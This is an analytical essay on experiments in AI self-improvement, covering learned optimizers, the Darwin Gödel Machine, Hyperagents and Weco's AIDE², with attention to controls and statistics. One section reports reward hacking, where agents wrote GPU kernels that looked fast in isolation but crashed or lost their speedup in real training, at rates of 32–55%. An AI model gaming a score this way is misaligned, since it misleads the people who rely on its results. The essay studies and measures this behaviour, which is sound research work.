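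AlgoPerf also includes held-out variants of six workloads, with changes such as a different activation function. If an entry is too slow on a variant, it loses its score on the original workload. In the first division, a version of Schedule-Free AdamW used 29% of the allowed time to train a network that classifies molecules. On the variant, it needed 61%, more than four times as long as the fastest entry, so its result on the original didn't count.

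Average speedup is a more forgiving measure, because it counts a missed target as if the entry had reached it just as time ran out. One entry, CASPR Adaptive, had valid results on only four of the eight workloads but came third in average speedup.

### When the outer loop pays for itself

A learned algorithm has to save more compute than it took to produce. If the outer loop uses C units of compute and the new learner saves s units on each later task, it breaks even after C/s tasks. For example, if C is 1,000 and s is 2, it breaks even after 500 tasks. Rezk and colleagues point out that only new tasks should count, because the outer loop has already produced good solutions to the tasks it trained on.

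Occasional failures can delay this considerably. Metz, Harrison and colleagues estimate that VeLO worked well on 90% to 95% of the tasks they tried. Suppose that one task in ten fails in the example above, and that each failure costs 10 units. The average saving per task falls to

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 units,

so the outer loop breaks even after 1,250 tasks instead of 500.

Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours. The small tasks in its benchmark take less than an hour each on one chip. If VeLO reduced an hour of training to 15 minutes, it would save 45 minutes per task and would need about 3.9 million tasks to save as much compute as its own training used. If the user would otherwise have tried 15 learning rates, VeLO would replace 15 hours of training with 15 minutes, and about 200,000 tasks would be enough. The assumption about tuning changes the number of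 tasks needed by a factor of about 20.

These figures are illustrative, and they probably favor VeLO because they count steps saved rather than time saved. On one workload, Rezk and colleagues measured 1.48 seconds per step for VeLO and 1.07 for NAdamW. Savings on large models would offset the compute used to train VeLO much sooner, but VeLO did worst on those models, and wider use doesn't help offset that compute where VeLO saves nothing.

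The same calculation applies to an agent that revises its own improver. The resources used for a revision include those used for failed attempts and for the tests needed to choose it. A better improver may not be worth those resources if the system will use it for only a few more rounds.

### Learned optimizers that train learned optimizers

On many tasks, VeLO trained networks better than Adam did from the same start and in the same number of steps. This is a second-order gain, with the optimizer as the improver and the networks as the systems it improves. It is not a recursive gain, because VeLO did not help produce itself. Ordinary meta-learning can show that a fixed outer loop has made a better learner, but the process that makes learners may not have improved. The main run in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* had the same structure, with a language-model agent in the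 outer loop.

To get closer to recursion, a learned optimizer also has to work in the outer loop, where optimizers are themselves trained. In 2020, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained an optimizer with Adam in the outer loop, then used the finished optimizer in Adam's place to train new ones from random weights. For the first 10,000 steps, the new optimizers improved about as quickly as they did with Adam, but then they got worse.

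Evolution strategies still estimated the gradients in this experiment, and a handwritten rule limited the size of those gradients. Without that rule, the learned optimizer made no progress. The researchers compared how well the first-generation optimizer and Adam trained optimizers, but they did not test the second generation in that role, so the experiment could not show a recursive gain.

VeLO was much better at training ordinary networks, but this did not make it reliable at training optimizers. Metz, Harrison and colleagues used it to train a new optimizer of the same design on about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, but training became unstable after about 500 steps. VeLO did train an older design for three days, but the result was no better than Adam with a tuned learning rate. The researchers concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach".

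A year earlier, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) had trained learned optimizers without Adam, in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*. They started with ten learned optimizers with random weights, which trained one another. About every three hours, a fixed procedure picked two optimizers and compared them on 100 tasks. It kept the weights of the better one and the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time, it then chose a different trainer at random from the population.

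The optimizers hardly improved at first, and some became unstable. Progress sped up after several days, and by the end of the ten-day run the optimizers outperformed Adam, even when Adam's learning rate was tuned separately for each task. The experiment ran on 500,000 processor cores, or about 13,700 core-years. Metz, Freeman and colleagues describe the system as one of the first in machine learning to speed up its own learning by training itself.

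That may be right, but the main evidence is that progress accelerated, and this may have happened because further gains became easier. A feedback loop is somewhat more plausible here than in most such cases because the selection procedure only copied weights, so all new weights came from updates by the learned optimizers. But even poor updates can lead to progress if selection keeps the lucky ones, as in biological evolution. The final tests also used the kinds of tasks that the optimizers had trained on.

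To test whether later optimizers were better at making optimizers, researchers could freeze an early optimizer and a late one, have each train new optimizers from the same random weights, and compare how well those new optimizers train networks on held-out tasks. The paper reports no such comparison, so it doesn't establish that later optimizers were better at this. Comparisons of outer loops are uncommon in general. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that there was a "severe lack" of them before their own.

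### A network that changes its own weights

In all of these experiments, the trainer and the learner were separate networks, or at least separate copies. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, combined them in a network that can change all of its own weights, an idea that Schmidhuber had proposed in 1993. At each step, the network produces an action together with two lists of numbers, a key k and a query q, and a rate β. Leaving out the functions that keep these values within bounds, the weight matrix W then changes by

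ΔW = β (Wq − Wk) ⊗ k.

This makes the network's future response to k more like its current response to q. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second, so two short lists determine changes to a whole table of weights. Since W also produces k, q and β, each change to W affects how the network will change itself later.

A fixed selection rule remains, although there is no outer optimizer. It keeps a collection of versions of the network and runs those with higher average rewards more often. Each run produces another modified version, which joins the collection. Unlike the success-story algorithm, this rule can develop many versions side by side. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether the rule should count as a simple outer optimizer.

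They compared self-modification with hill climbing, which used the same selection rule but replaced the network's own changes with random noise of a tuned size. This control shows how far selection can get by itself. In a game with two levers, one of which always paid out, both methods did equally well. The network found the right lever after about 40 rounds of modification and selection. In Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying network learned faster than hill climbing and eventually kept the pole up for about 100 steps.

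Kirsch and Schmidhuber take the Cartpole result as a sign that selection favored better ways of self-modifying as well as better ways of balancing the pole. Another explanation is that changes of the form ΔW were more useful than random noise from the start and never improved. Comparing early and late versions of the network could help decide between these explanations, but the same weights control both the pole and the self-modifications, so the late version would start with a better policy. A fairer test would give both versions a new task on which they start equally bad and measure how quickly each improves.

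## Comparing old and new improvers from the same starting point

A matched-start comparison is simplest when the improver is a separate piece of code. Researchers can then freeze an early version and a late version and have each try to improve the same agent. If the late version produces a larger gain, it is the better improver, at least for that agent and those tasks.

In many self-modifying systems, every new agent carries its own edited copy of the improver, so researchers who want to freeze the improver have to restore the original before each attempt. The attempts can still build on one another. For example, an improver's fourth attempt might start from an agent it produced in its third.

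The fixed-improver control is a more common test and takes less compute. Researchers run the whole system twice from the same start, once as designed and once with the first improver making every change. If the normal run ends with a higher score, its later improvers were probably better than the first on the whole. But the two runs soon contain different agents, so this control can't show how much better any particular improver was.

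### Three systems that rewrite their own improvers

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an improver that works on its own code. The first version is a short program that asks a language model for several better versions of a solution and returns the one with the highest score. Each later version comes from the one before it:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

Here L is the language model and û is the "meta-utility", which rates an improver by how much it improves solutions to other problems. Improver t−1 receives its own code to improve, and its output becomes improver t. If all the candidates start with the same solutions and can call the model equally often, choosing between them by û is a small matched-start comparison. The design also relies on the intuition that programs good at improving other solutions will be good at improving themselves.

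STOP worked on narrow algorithmic problems, while *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) used a general coding agent. In its system, SICA, the best agent so far writes the next one. Half of an agent's rating comes from its accuracy, a quarter from its cost and a quarter from its speed. Saving $1 or 30 seconds per task counts as much as five extra points of accuracy. The rating doesn't include how well an agent edits other agents, so an agent can become the improver because it is cheap to run.

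SICA's accuracy on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53% in a single run of 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. The main results don't include a run in which the original agent did all the editing, so it is unclear whether a fixed improver would have done as well. The system hardly improved on two sets of science and mathematics questions. The starting agent averaged 76% on them, while o3-mini, one of the models it could call, scored 87% and 79% by itself. This left little room for a better harness to help, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the additions interrupted the model's reasoning.

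Zhang and colleagues ran a fixed-improver control for the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the original agent edited every parent while the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed the same. They also tested a version that always modified the best agent, as SICA does, and a version without an archive.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) | Children that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
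|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The original agent still produced about 60% of the full system's gain on both benchmarks, so most of the improvement did not require a better improver. Li and colleagues reasonably take the remaining gap as evidence that the improved descendants contributed. The last column is more direct evidence, because it measures the edits themselves. Of the 80 children in each run, about 41 could still edit code in the full system, compared with 26 in the control. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the children were independent, but they aren't fully independent because siblings share most of their code.

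The scores are less convincing, because the Polyglot gap is five tasks out of 50 and the search also used those tasks to choose agents. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs of the control. If the control varied as little as the full system did, luck would be unlikely to explain the gap. It is also puzzling that the version that always modified the best agent scored about the same as the control, even though it could rewrite its improver. A better improver may help only if the system also chooses well which agents to modify.

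In both the full system and the control, OpenAI's o1 performed the fixed step that sets what the agent works on next. Any gain in the agent's ability to improve itself was therefore in carrying out changes rather than in deciding what to change.

### An improver that can rewrite all of itself

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues removed this fixed step, so the improver also decides what to change. The starting point is very simple. The first task agent calls a foundation model once and returns the answer. The first improver has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and its only instruction is to "modify any part of the codebase". It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left.

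The main experiment used two kinds of tasks in the same run. In paper review, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns. Agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write a reward that would get the robot's body as high as possible, which requires jumping.

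Each method had 100 rounds and five separate runs. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, original improver frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
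| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

These 95% intervals come from repeatedly resampling the five runs and taking the median each time. With only five runs, they extend from the lowest result to the highest, because the lowest and highest runs are each the median in about 6% of resamples, and the interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end. The worst Hyperagents run therefore beat the best run with a frozen improver on both kinds of tasks.

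The size of the gap in paper review is misleading, though. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers weren't in the required format, not because the model couldn't judge papers. One later agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so an agent can score about half just by giving valid answers. The frozen improver never reliably produced agents that reached that score.

The same fault may also have lowered the frozen improver's score in robot reward design. If an agent failed the first ten paper reviews, the system gave it zero for all remaining paper review and robot reward tasks. An agent that designed better robot rewards but formatted its reviews badly could therefore look no better than its parent.

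Customizing the Darwin Gödel Machine by hand had almost as much effect as making the improver editable. After a person rewrote the instructions that tell the agent what to work on, the remaining differences from Hyperagents were not statistically significant. In the robot task, however, Hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the customized system's median score was 0.348, the same score a robot gets by standing as tall as it can.

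Hyperagents had no advantage in coding, where the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instructions already suited the tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The improvers' code partly shows what they learned. The original instruction does not mention test results, but later improvers summarized them before making changes, kept a history of scores, and wrote notes on which changes had worked. One improver checked whether an agent gave nearly the same answer to every task. After it detected an agent that accepted 99% of papers, the next changes raised accuracy from 49% to 63%. Another improver planned large changes when it had many rounds left and small ones near the end.

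These habits sound useful for any kind of task. Zhang and colleagues tested this by moving the improvers to a kind of task they had never worked on.

### Moving the improvers to mathematics grading

The new task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. An agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines. It chooses one of four grades, and its score is the share of its grades that match human experts' grades.

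Zhang and colleagues measured the improvers with imp@k, the gain from the starting agent to the best agent that a frozen improver makes in k attempts. They picked the best agent by its score on 100 validation tasks and then tested it on 100 other tasks, so a lucky test score could not affect which agent they picked.

The researchers took one agent from each of the five earlier runs and moved it to the new task. They froze each agent's improver and gave it 50 attempts. The transferred agents first scored 0.0, like the original agent, because they had never graded mathematics. Their median imp@50 was 0.630 (interval 0.540 to 0.630), compared with 0.0 (interval 0.0 to 0.130) for the original agent. Agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine also had a median of 0.0 when they worked under that system's procedure, so the system's success on the earlier tasks had not made its agents better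 improvers here.

This result alone does not show that the transferred improvers were better, because each came with its own task agent. Those agents may have been easier to improve than the original agent, like the bacteria that Woods and colleagues called eventual winners.

### Swapping the task agent and the improver

To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues listed every code change between the original agent and each transferred agent. They then built one version with only the changes to the task agent and another with only the changes to the improver. They again ran 50 rounds on mathematics grading, restoring the starting improver in every round. The table shows the median imp@50.

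| | Original improver | Transferred improver |
|---|---|---|
| Original task agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Transferred task agent | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The matched-start comparison in the top row is the paper's strongest evidence that the improvers got better. The five transferred improvers came from separate runs, and all did far better than the original improver. Their lowest result was 0.55, and the original improver's highest was 0.13.

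The left column shows that the transferred task agents were not much easier to improve. The original improver's results with them were 0.56, 0.19, 0.10, 0.0 and 0.0, so one may have been a better starting point, but no transferred improver needed a better starting point. Changes to shared files, such as tools that both parts use, would have remained in both versions, but they evidently weren't enough without the new improver.

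The improvers also wrote their own changes without human editing, which makes a recursive gain plausible. Establishing one would require a further control that removes the predecessors' contribution, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which wrote the modifications, might have written an equally good improver in one attempt if asked. The success of the customized Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that a short piece of human work can replace much of what the improvers learned.

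### Repairing the output format

The main objection to the swap experiment is that the original agent scored 0.0 on mathematics grading, as in paper review, because its output was not in the required format. Part of the 0.620 gain therefore comes from correcting the format, which let the score reflect ability the model already had.

That part may be large. ProofAutoGrader, a grader that researchers wrote by hand, scored 0.670 on the same test tasks, slightly above what the transferred improvers achieved in 50 attempts. It consists of one long prompt and a few lines of code that extract the grade, so a working format and some sensible instructions are enough to reach that score.

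The individual results also fit this explanation. All 20 runs in the swap experiment gained either 0.19 or less, or 0.54 or more. If progress had been gradual, some runs would probably have finished in between. One would expect this gap if a single repair were worth about half the marks and later changes added little.

The transferred improvers also came from runs in which the paper-review agent began with this same fault, so their code may have contained advice about checking the output format. That would make them better prepared for a familiar fault, much as Barnett's bacteria became very good at one recurring change. Paper review and mathematics grading also both require an agent to read a long text and choose from a few labels, so a transfer to coding would be a harder test.

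The gain still has value, because an improver that finds why every answer scores zero and fixes the cause is better than one that doesn't. But the original improver was very weak and wasn't even instructed to look at the test results. It would be useful to compare the transferred improvers with the original improver given one more sentence of instruction, to read those results and fix the most common failure.

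Another good test would give both the old and new improvers an agent that already works. Zhang and colleagues gave ProofAutoGrader to a transferred improver, left self-modification on for 200 rounds, and raised the grader's test score from 0.670 to 0.700. On the whole benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. These are real improvements to a good grader, but much smaller than 0.620. They also don't show a second-order gain, because the original improver did not get the same chance to improve ProofAutoGrader.

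### How the researchers chose the improvers

Each transferred agent had the highest depth-discounted gain among its descendants (γ = 0.6) of any agent in its run with at least three descendants. The original agent went through no such selection.

Choosing the agents by their results on the earlier tasks does not inflate the gains in mathematics, because any luck their descendants had on those tasks would not carry over. But because the agents were selected, the comparison shows only that each run contained at least one improver much better than the first, and that the researchers could identify it from its descendants' gains. The average improver near the end of a run may not have been better than the first one.

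To learn about the average improver, researchers could give the same test to agents picked at random from the last 20 rounds. They could also compare ways of choosing which agents to test. The documentation for the Hyperagents code, hosted on Mintlify, lists two alternatives to the method used in the experiment. One picks agents by their own scores, and the other compares each descendant with its immediate parent. If agents with high scores of their own were equally good improvers, there would be less reason to judge agents by their descendants.

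### A head start or a lasting advantage

Zhang and colleagues also ran the complete system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, with self-modification on. It reached 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720) starting from the transferred agents and 0.610 (interval 0.510 to 0.680) starting from the original agent. The difference was not statistically significant.

| Test | Original agent | Transferred agents |
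|---|---|---|
| 50 rounds, improver frozen (gain from 0.0) | 0.0 | 0.630 |
| 200 rounds, improver free to change (final score) | 0.610 | 0.640 |

The transferred agents scored hardly any higher after 200 rounds with an editable improver than after 50 with a frozen one, and the original agent had almost caught up. These results fit a head start better than a lasting advantage in the rate of improvement. Suppose the original improver needs 60 rounds to repair the output format and a transferred improver needs 10. If they are equally good afterwards, the transferred improver stays 50 rounds ahead, but that lead stops mattering once both run out of easy changes. A lasting advantage would widen its lead with each later improvement.

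The experiment can't rule out a lasting advantage, because both systems may have been close to the highest score the model could reach. In the progress-curve model, h was probably so low by then that even a much better improver would have added little. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point and note that the transferred agents progressed faster at first. They say the results suggest that self-improvements "can potentially accumulate". This is possible, but a difference of 0.03 with widely overlapping intervals is very weak support for it.

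It is also unclear whether the original agent caught up because it had four times as many rounds as in the frozen test or because it could rewrite its improver. Freezing the original improver for all 200 rounds would separate these explanations. If the agent still reached about 0.6, the earlier result of 0.0 would mainly mean that the original improver was slow. If the agent stayed near zero, that would suggest it needed self-modification to catch up.

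Testing in a third domain would help show whether the improvers themselves had converged. Researchers could freeze the improver from each 200-round run and give both a new kind of task, starting with an agent that works but has plenty of room to improve. This would avoid the ceiling that both systems seem to have reached in mathematics grading.

### What five runs can establish

The paper reports that the transferred agents' imp@50 was significantly higher than the original agent's (p < 0.05, Wilcoxon signed-rank test). The test ranks the differences between paired results by size and calculates how often chance would favour one side so strongly.

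With five pairs, each difference can be positive or negative, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns if the two methods are equally good. All five differences favour the transferred agents in only one pattern, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031. An exact two-sided test also counts the pattern in which all five favour the original agent, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and it can never reach p < 0.05 with five pairs.

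The documentation on Mintlify describes the comparisons in the code as one-sided, which explains the reported result. A one-sided test is fine if the researchers chose the direction in advance, and it was natural to expect the transferred agents to do better. But "p < 0.05" then means only that all five pairs differed in the expected direction. If just the smallest difference had gone the other way, the p-value would have been 0.0625. The software also tests every pair of methods, which makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance.

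The choice of test makes little practical difference in the swap experiment. A test that treats the original and transferred improvers' runs as two separate groups is more natural, because there is no obvious reason to pair individual runs. Ten results can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only one puts the five highest in the transferred group, as happened here. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008. The frozen-improver comparisons in paper review and robot reward design would give the same value because their groups do not overlap either.

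Chance is thus a poor explanation for the difference between the improvers. Five runs are much less informative about small differences, such as 0.640 versus 0.610. More runs would not fix the problem with the starting agent's format.

### Unequal computation and fixed parts

The comparison matched the number of attempts, but not the computation used in each one. An evolved improver can call the foundation model more often before it submits a new agent, up to a time limit. It could try several versions within one attempt and keep the best. Some of the 0.620 may therefore come from using more computation, whereas a strict second-order gain requires better use of the same amount. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing methods at equal token counts, cost or running time. They estimate that the modifications in a 100-round run use about 33 million tokens, but this doesn't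 show how much each frozen improver used.

The tasks, evaluator, foundation model and rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues say improvement levels off within a few hundred rounds, possibly because the tasks and scoring never change. They conclude that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

The researchers also tried letting the system edit its rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. In every run, the system soon wrote a rule that balanced choosing high-scoring agents against choosing rarely tried ones. Average performance on paper review and robot reward design was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. The differences were not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the system's rules were better than random choice.

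Finally, imp@50 measures only improvements to the task agent. A transferred improver may be much better than the original at building a mathematics grader but no better at building another improver. The ignition test comes closer to measuring the ability to build improvers by having a self-improved agent and a reference agent each run the improvement loop from a matched starting point.

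## Testing whether an improved system outdoes the one that made it

When a self-modifying system produces a successor, researchers can give both the same improvement task and compare the results. This is the most direct way to look for a recursive gain, but it takes a lot of compute, because each data point requires a full search for improvements and two searches by the same improver can end quite differently.

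### The same gain with less work

Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published a formal version of this comparison in October 2026 in *From Grind to Grasp*. It has two conditions. The producer must have helped to cause the successor, so that changing some part of the producer would have changed how the successor came about. The successor must also be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer, or a larger one with the same work. For a comparable improvement, the condition is

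w(rₜ₊₁, q, λ) < w(rₜ, q, λ).

Here rₜ is the producer, rₜ₊₁ is the successor, and w is the least work a system needs to achieve an improvement of size q. Each system may receive outside information only up to a limit λ, because a good hint can replace a lot of work.

Each system, rₜ and rₜ₊₁, must produce something better than itself by q. Sunehag measures gains this way because a fixed target gets easier to reach as a system approaches it. If the target is 60 points, an agent that scores 55 will probably need less work to reach it than one that scores 40, even if it is no better at finding improvements. Requiring both agents to gain 5 points removes that advantage.

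The two systems still start from different places, so the criterion, like a progress curve, reflects both how good the improver is and how easy further gains are. The invented system Y would fail it despite having a better improver, because Y needed 20 attempts to gain 5 points at the end of its run, the same as at the beginning. Sunehag's criterion shows whether a system's progress takes less effort over time, while a matched start is better for finding out whether the improver is responsible.

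Real agents are partly random, so Sunehag also gives a version that compares the budgets two systems need to succeed with the same reliability. Suppose each attempt by an agent has a 5% chance of producing the required gain, and each attempt by its successor has a 10% chance. To be 90% sure of the gain, the agent needs 45 attempts and the successor needs 22.

Even a simple program can meet the criterion. In one of Sunehag's examples, a program looks up words in an unsorted catalogue. During each search it sorts part of the catalogue into groups and keeps them, so the next round takes less work. If someone undoes the first division into groups from a round, the next round takes as much work as that round did, which confirms that the saving came from the program's own earlier work. The program has become better only at searching this catalogue.

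Such savings can't continue forever. If an improvement of a given size first takes w₀ steps and each successor saves at least one, there can be at most w₀ − 1 reductions. A longer series of recursive gains requires larger improvements or a different limit on outside information.

### How AIDE² works

The company Weco AI ran a test of this kind in September 2026 with AIDE², its system for rewriting AI research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes the test and the longer run that produced the agent used in it.

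AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a way to score it. The agent edits the code again and again until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which covers both its calls to the foundation model and the cost of running its solutions. It then submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one. The grade of research agent a is

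g(a) = (1/T) Σ sₜ(xₜ),

where T is the number of tasks, xₜ is the solution that the agent submits for task t, and sₜ is its score on hidden data. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, writing programs for problems like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

While it works, the research agent sees only a public score for each solution, so it can't directly optimize the score that decides its grade. This mattered in practice, since across three runs about a quarter of the graded rewrites that lost to the best agent so far had beaten it on the public score. The fixed budget is meant to prevent an agent from getting a better grade just by spending more.

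The main run lasted eight days and began with AIDE₀, a simplified version of an older Weco agent. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. AIDE² accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, a commercial agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

AIDE-human was also the outer agent and wrote all 99 proposals. It used Claude Opus 4.7 throughout, while the research agents used Gemini 3 Flash. Weco calls the loop recursive because each accepted rewrite became the code that the outer agent edited next. But the outer agent itself never changed, and the research agents did none of the rewriting.

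The research agents improve other code. They began each task with the same code and budget, and the later agents achieved more, so the run shows a second-order gain at their level. It doesn't show a recursive gain, because a fixed outer agent made all the changes to the research agents.

### What the rewritten agents did better

AIDE₀ always built on its highest-scoring solution and put the full history of its attempts into every prompt for drafting or improving a solution. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, divided its effort among five strategies and gave the foundation model a short summary of the history instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. When the budget is in dollars, shorter prompts leave money for more attempts.

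The additions in AIDE₈₅ include a rule for avoiding solutions with one lucky high score, but when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. Another addition is a patch for a grading fault in one task, where the hidden scoring script crashed on all its test cases if any one of them failed. Part of the rise in the grade may therefore come from more accurate grading on that task.

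The outer loop selected agents by their hidden grades, so the researchers also tested agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. ALE-Bench consists of programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of tasks in research codebases. In the WeatherBench 2 task, which was unlike anything in the main run, agents had to improve the physics code of a weather-forecasting model. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

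| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

Both rewritten agents beat AIDE₀ on every benchmark, so the improvements were real and fairly general. Most of the improvement came in the first half of the run. AIDE² accepted two more rewrites after AIDE₄₇, but only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose.

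The comparison with AIDE-human is less decisive. AIDE₈₅ has a clear lead on ALE-Bench, where AIDE-human did no better than the simplified starting agent. It probably has one on WeatherBench 2 too, though each agent had only three runs. Its leads on the other two benchmarks are within the margin of error.

The harness also helped other foundation models. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in AIDE₈₅, while the more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in AIDE₀. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and Fable 5 did about equally well in both harnesses.

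### A fall in reward hacking

A loop that selects agents by a score could produce agents that are good at inflating that score. To check for this, the researchers had the agents speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into code for training three kinds of neural network. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster by itself but then crashed or kept less than half of its speedup during training.

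The rate was 55% for AIDE₀, 39% for both AIDE₄₇ and AIDE-human, and 32% for AIDE₈₅. The main run had not included kernel tasks, and the grade did not measure reward hacking directly. However, the hidden grade favoured solutions that worked beyond the data the agent could see, which is a related skill. AIDE₈₅ also includes a reminder in every code-writing prompt that hidden data will decide the score. That reminder may have contributed to the fall, but the experiment didn't identify which rewrites caused it.

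The rates come from 38 kernel-network combinations, so the fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine combinations, or about two standard errors if the combinations are independent. The definition also includes kernels that failed in training because of an ordinary bug, and it excludes kernels with no speedup to lose. An agent could therefore lower its rate by writing more reliable kernels or by finding fewer speedups.

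### Seven, two and four accepted rewrites

Weco ran the whole procedure twice more, and those runs accepted two and four rewrites, making the average across all three runs 4.3. The improver described earlier, which learns nothing and makes 100 independent attempts, would set 4.2 records on average. The researchers take repeated acceptances as evidence of a sustained trend, since one good rewrite could be a fluke, but this many could also occur by chance.

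Seven acceptances is somewhat high, but such an improver would set at least seven records in about one run in nine. With three runs, the chance of this happening at least once is about 30%.

This is only a rough guide. Some proposals had bugs and received no grade, which slightly lowers the expected number of records. If 20 of the 99 had failed, the expected number would be 4.0. More importantly, the proposals were not independent, because each one edited the best agent so far. That may explain why the main run accepted five of its seven agents after the first ten, when independent draws would average 2.3 acceptances over the same stretch.

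The held-out benchmarks show that the rewrites weren't accepted through lucky grading alone. The counts show only that the outer agent produced improvements about as often as an improver that never gets better. This is expected, because the outer agent stayed the same throughout.

### The ignition test

Weco's researchers suggest that the loop can accelerate only if the agents it discovers run it better than the agent that discovered them. They call this comparison the ignition test. Under their rule, a research agent should take over the outer loop only if it passes the test.

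AIDE₄₇, the best agent after 50 steps of the main run, was the outer agent in three new runs of 50 steps, and AIDE-human was the outer agent in three others. All six runs began with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to be improved, so the two outer agents had the same starting point. AIDE₄₇ therefore spent its three runs as outer agent rewriting its own code.

| Outer agent | Runs | Mean final grade | Mean levelled off after |
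|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₄₇ | 3 | 0.780 | about 20 steps |
| AIDE-human | 3 | 0.782 | about 40 steps |

The final grades are almost the same. The difference in speed is more interesting, because reaching the same grade in half as many steps would be a comparable improvement with less work. But each mean combines only three runs, and the grades in each run rise in jumps, so the timing of a single jump can considerably shift the point where the mean levels off. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

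The final grade may also have been a poor measure. The main run finished at 0.778, so all three sets of searches ended close to 0.78, which may be a ceiling like the one in the mathematics-grading experiment. Counting the steps needed to reach a lower grade, such as 0.77, would be a better measure, provided the researchers chose that grade before seeing the curves.

The type of budget could also matter. AIDE₄₇ beat AIDE-human on the three benchmarks with a dollar limit, where its short prompts saved money. On FML-Bench, which limits the number of steps, the two agents performed about equally. The ignition test also limited steps, so any skill AIDE₄₇ had at fitting more attempts into a dollar budget would not have helped it there.

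Comparing AIDE₄₇ with AIDE-human is the right way to test whether an improved system outdoes the one that made it. But AIDE-human is a strong agent that was developed separately, so AIDE₄₇ could be much better than AIDE₀ at running the outer loop and still only equal AIDE-human. Running AIDE₀ as a third outer agent would show whether the rewrites had improved the ability to run the loop at all.

### How many runs a useful test needs

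With three runs per agent, the ignition test could not have produced a result significant at the conventional 0.05 level in a permutation test, which counts how often randomly regrouping the results would separate them at least as strongly. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if all three runs with AIDE₄₇ had beaten all three with AIDE-human, that split and its mirror image would be equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value would be 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per agent, complete separation would give 2/70, or about 0.03.

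Four runs are enough only if the groups don't overlap at all. A more realistic plan uses the standard approximation for a test that detects a true difference δ with 80% probability at the 5% level:

n ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²,

where n is the number of runs per agent and σ is the standard deviation between runs. Assume for illustration that σ is 0.01. The table includes a small correction for low numbers of runs.

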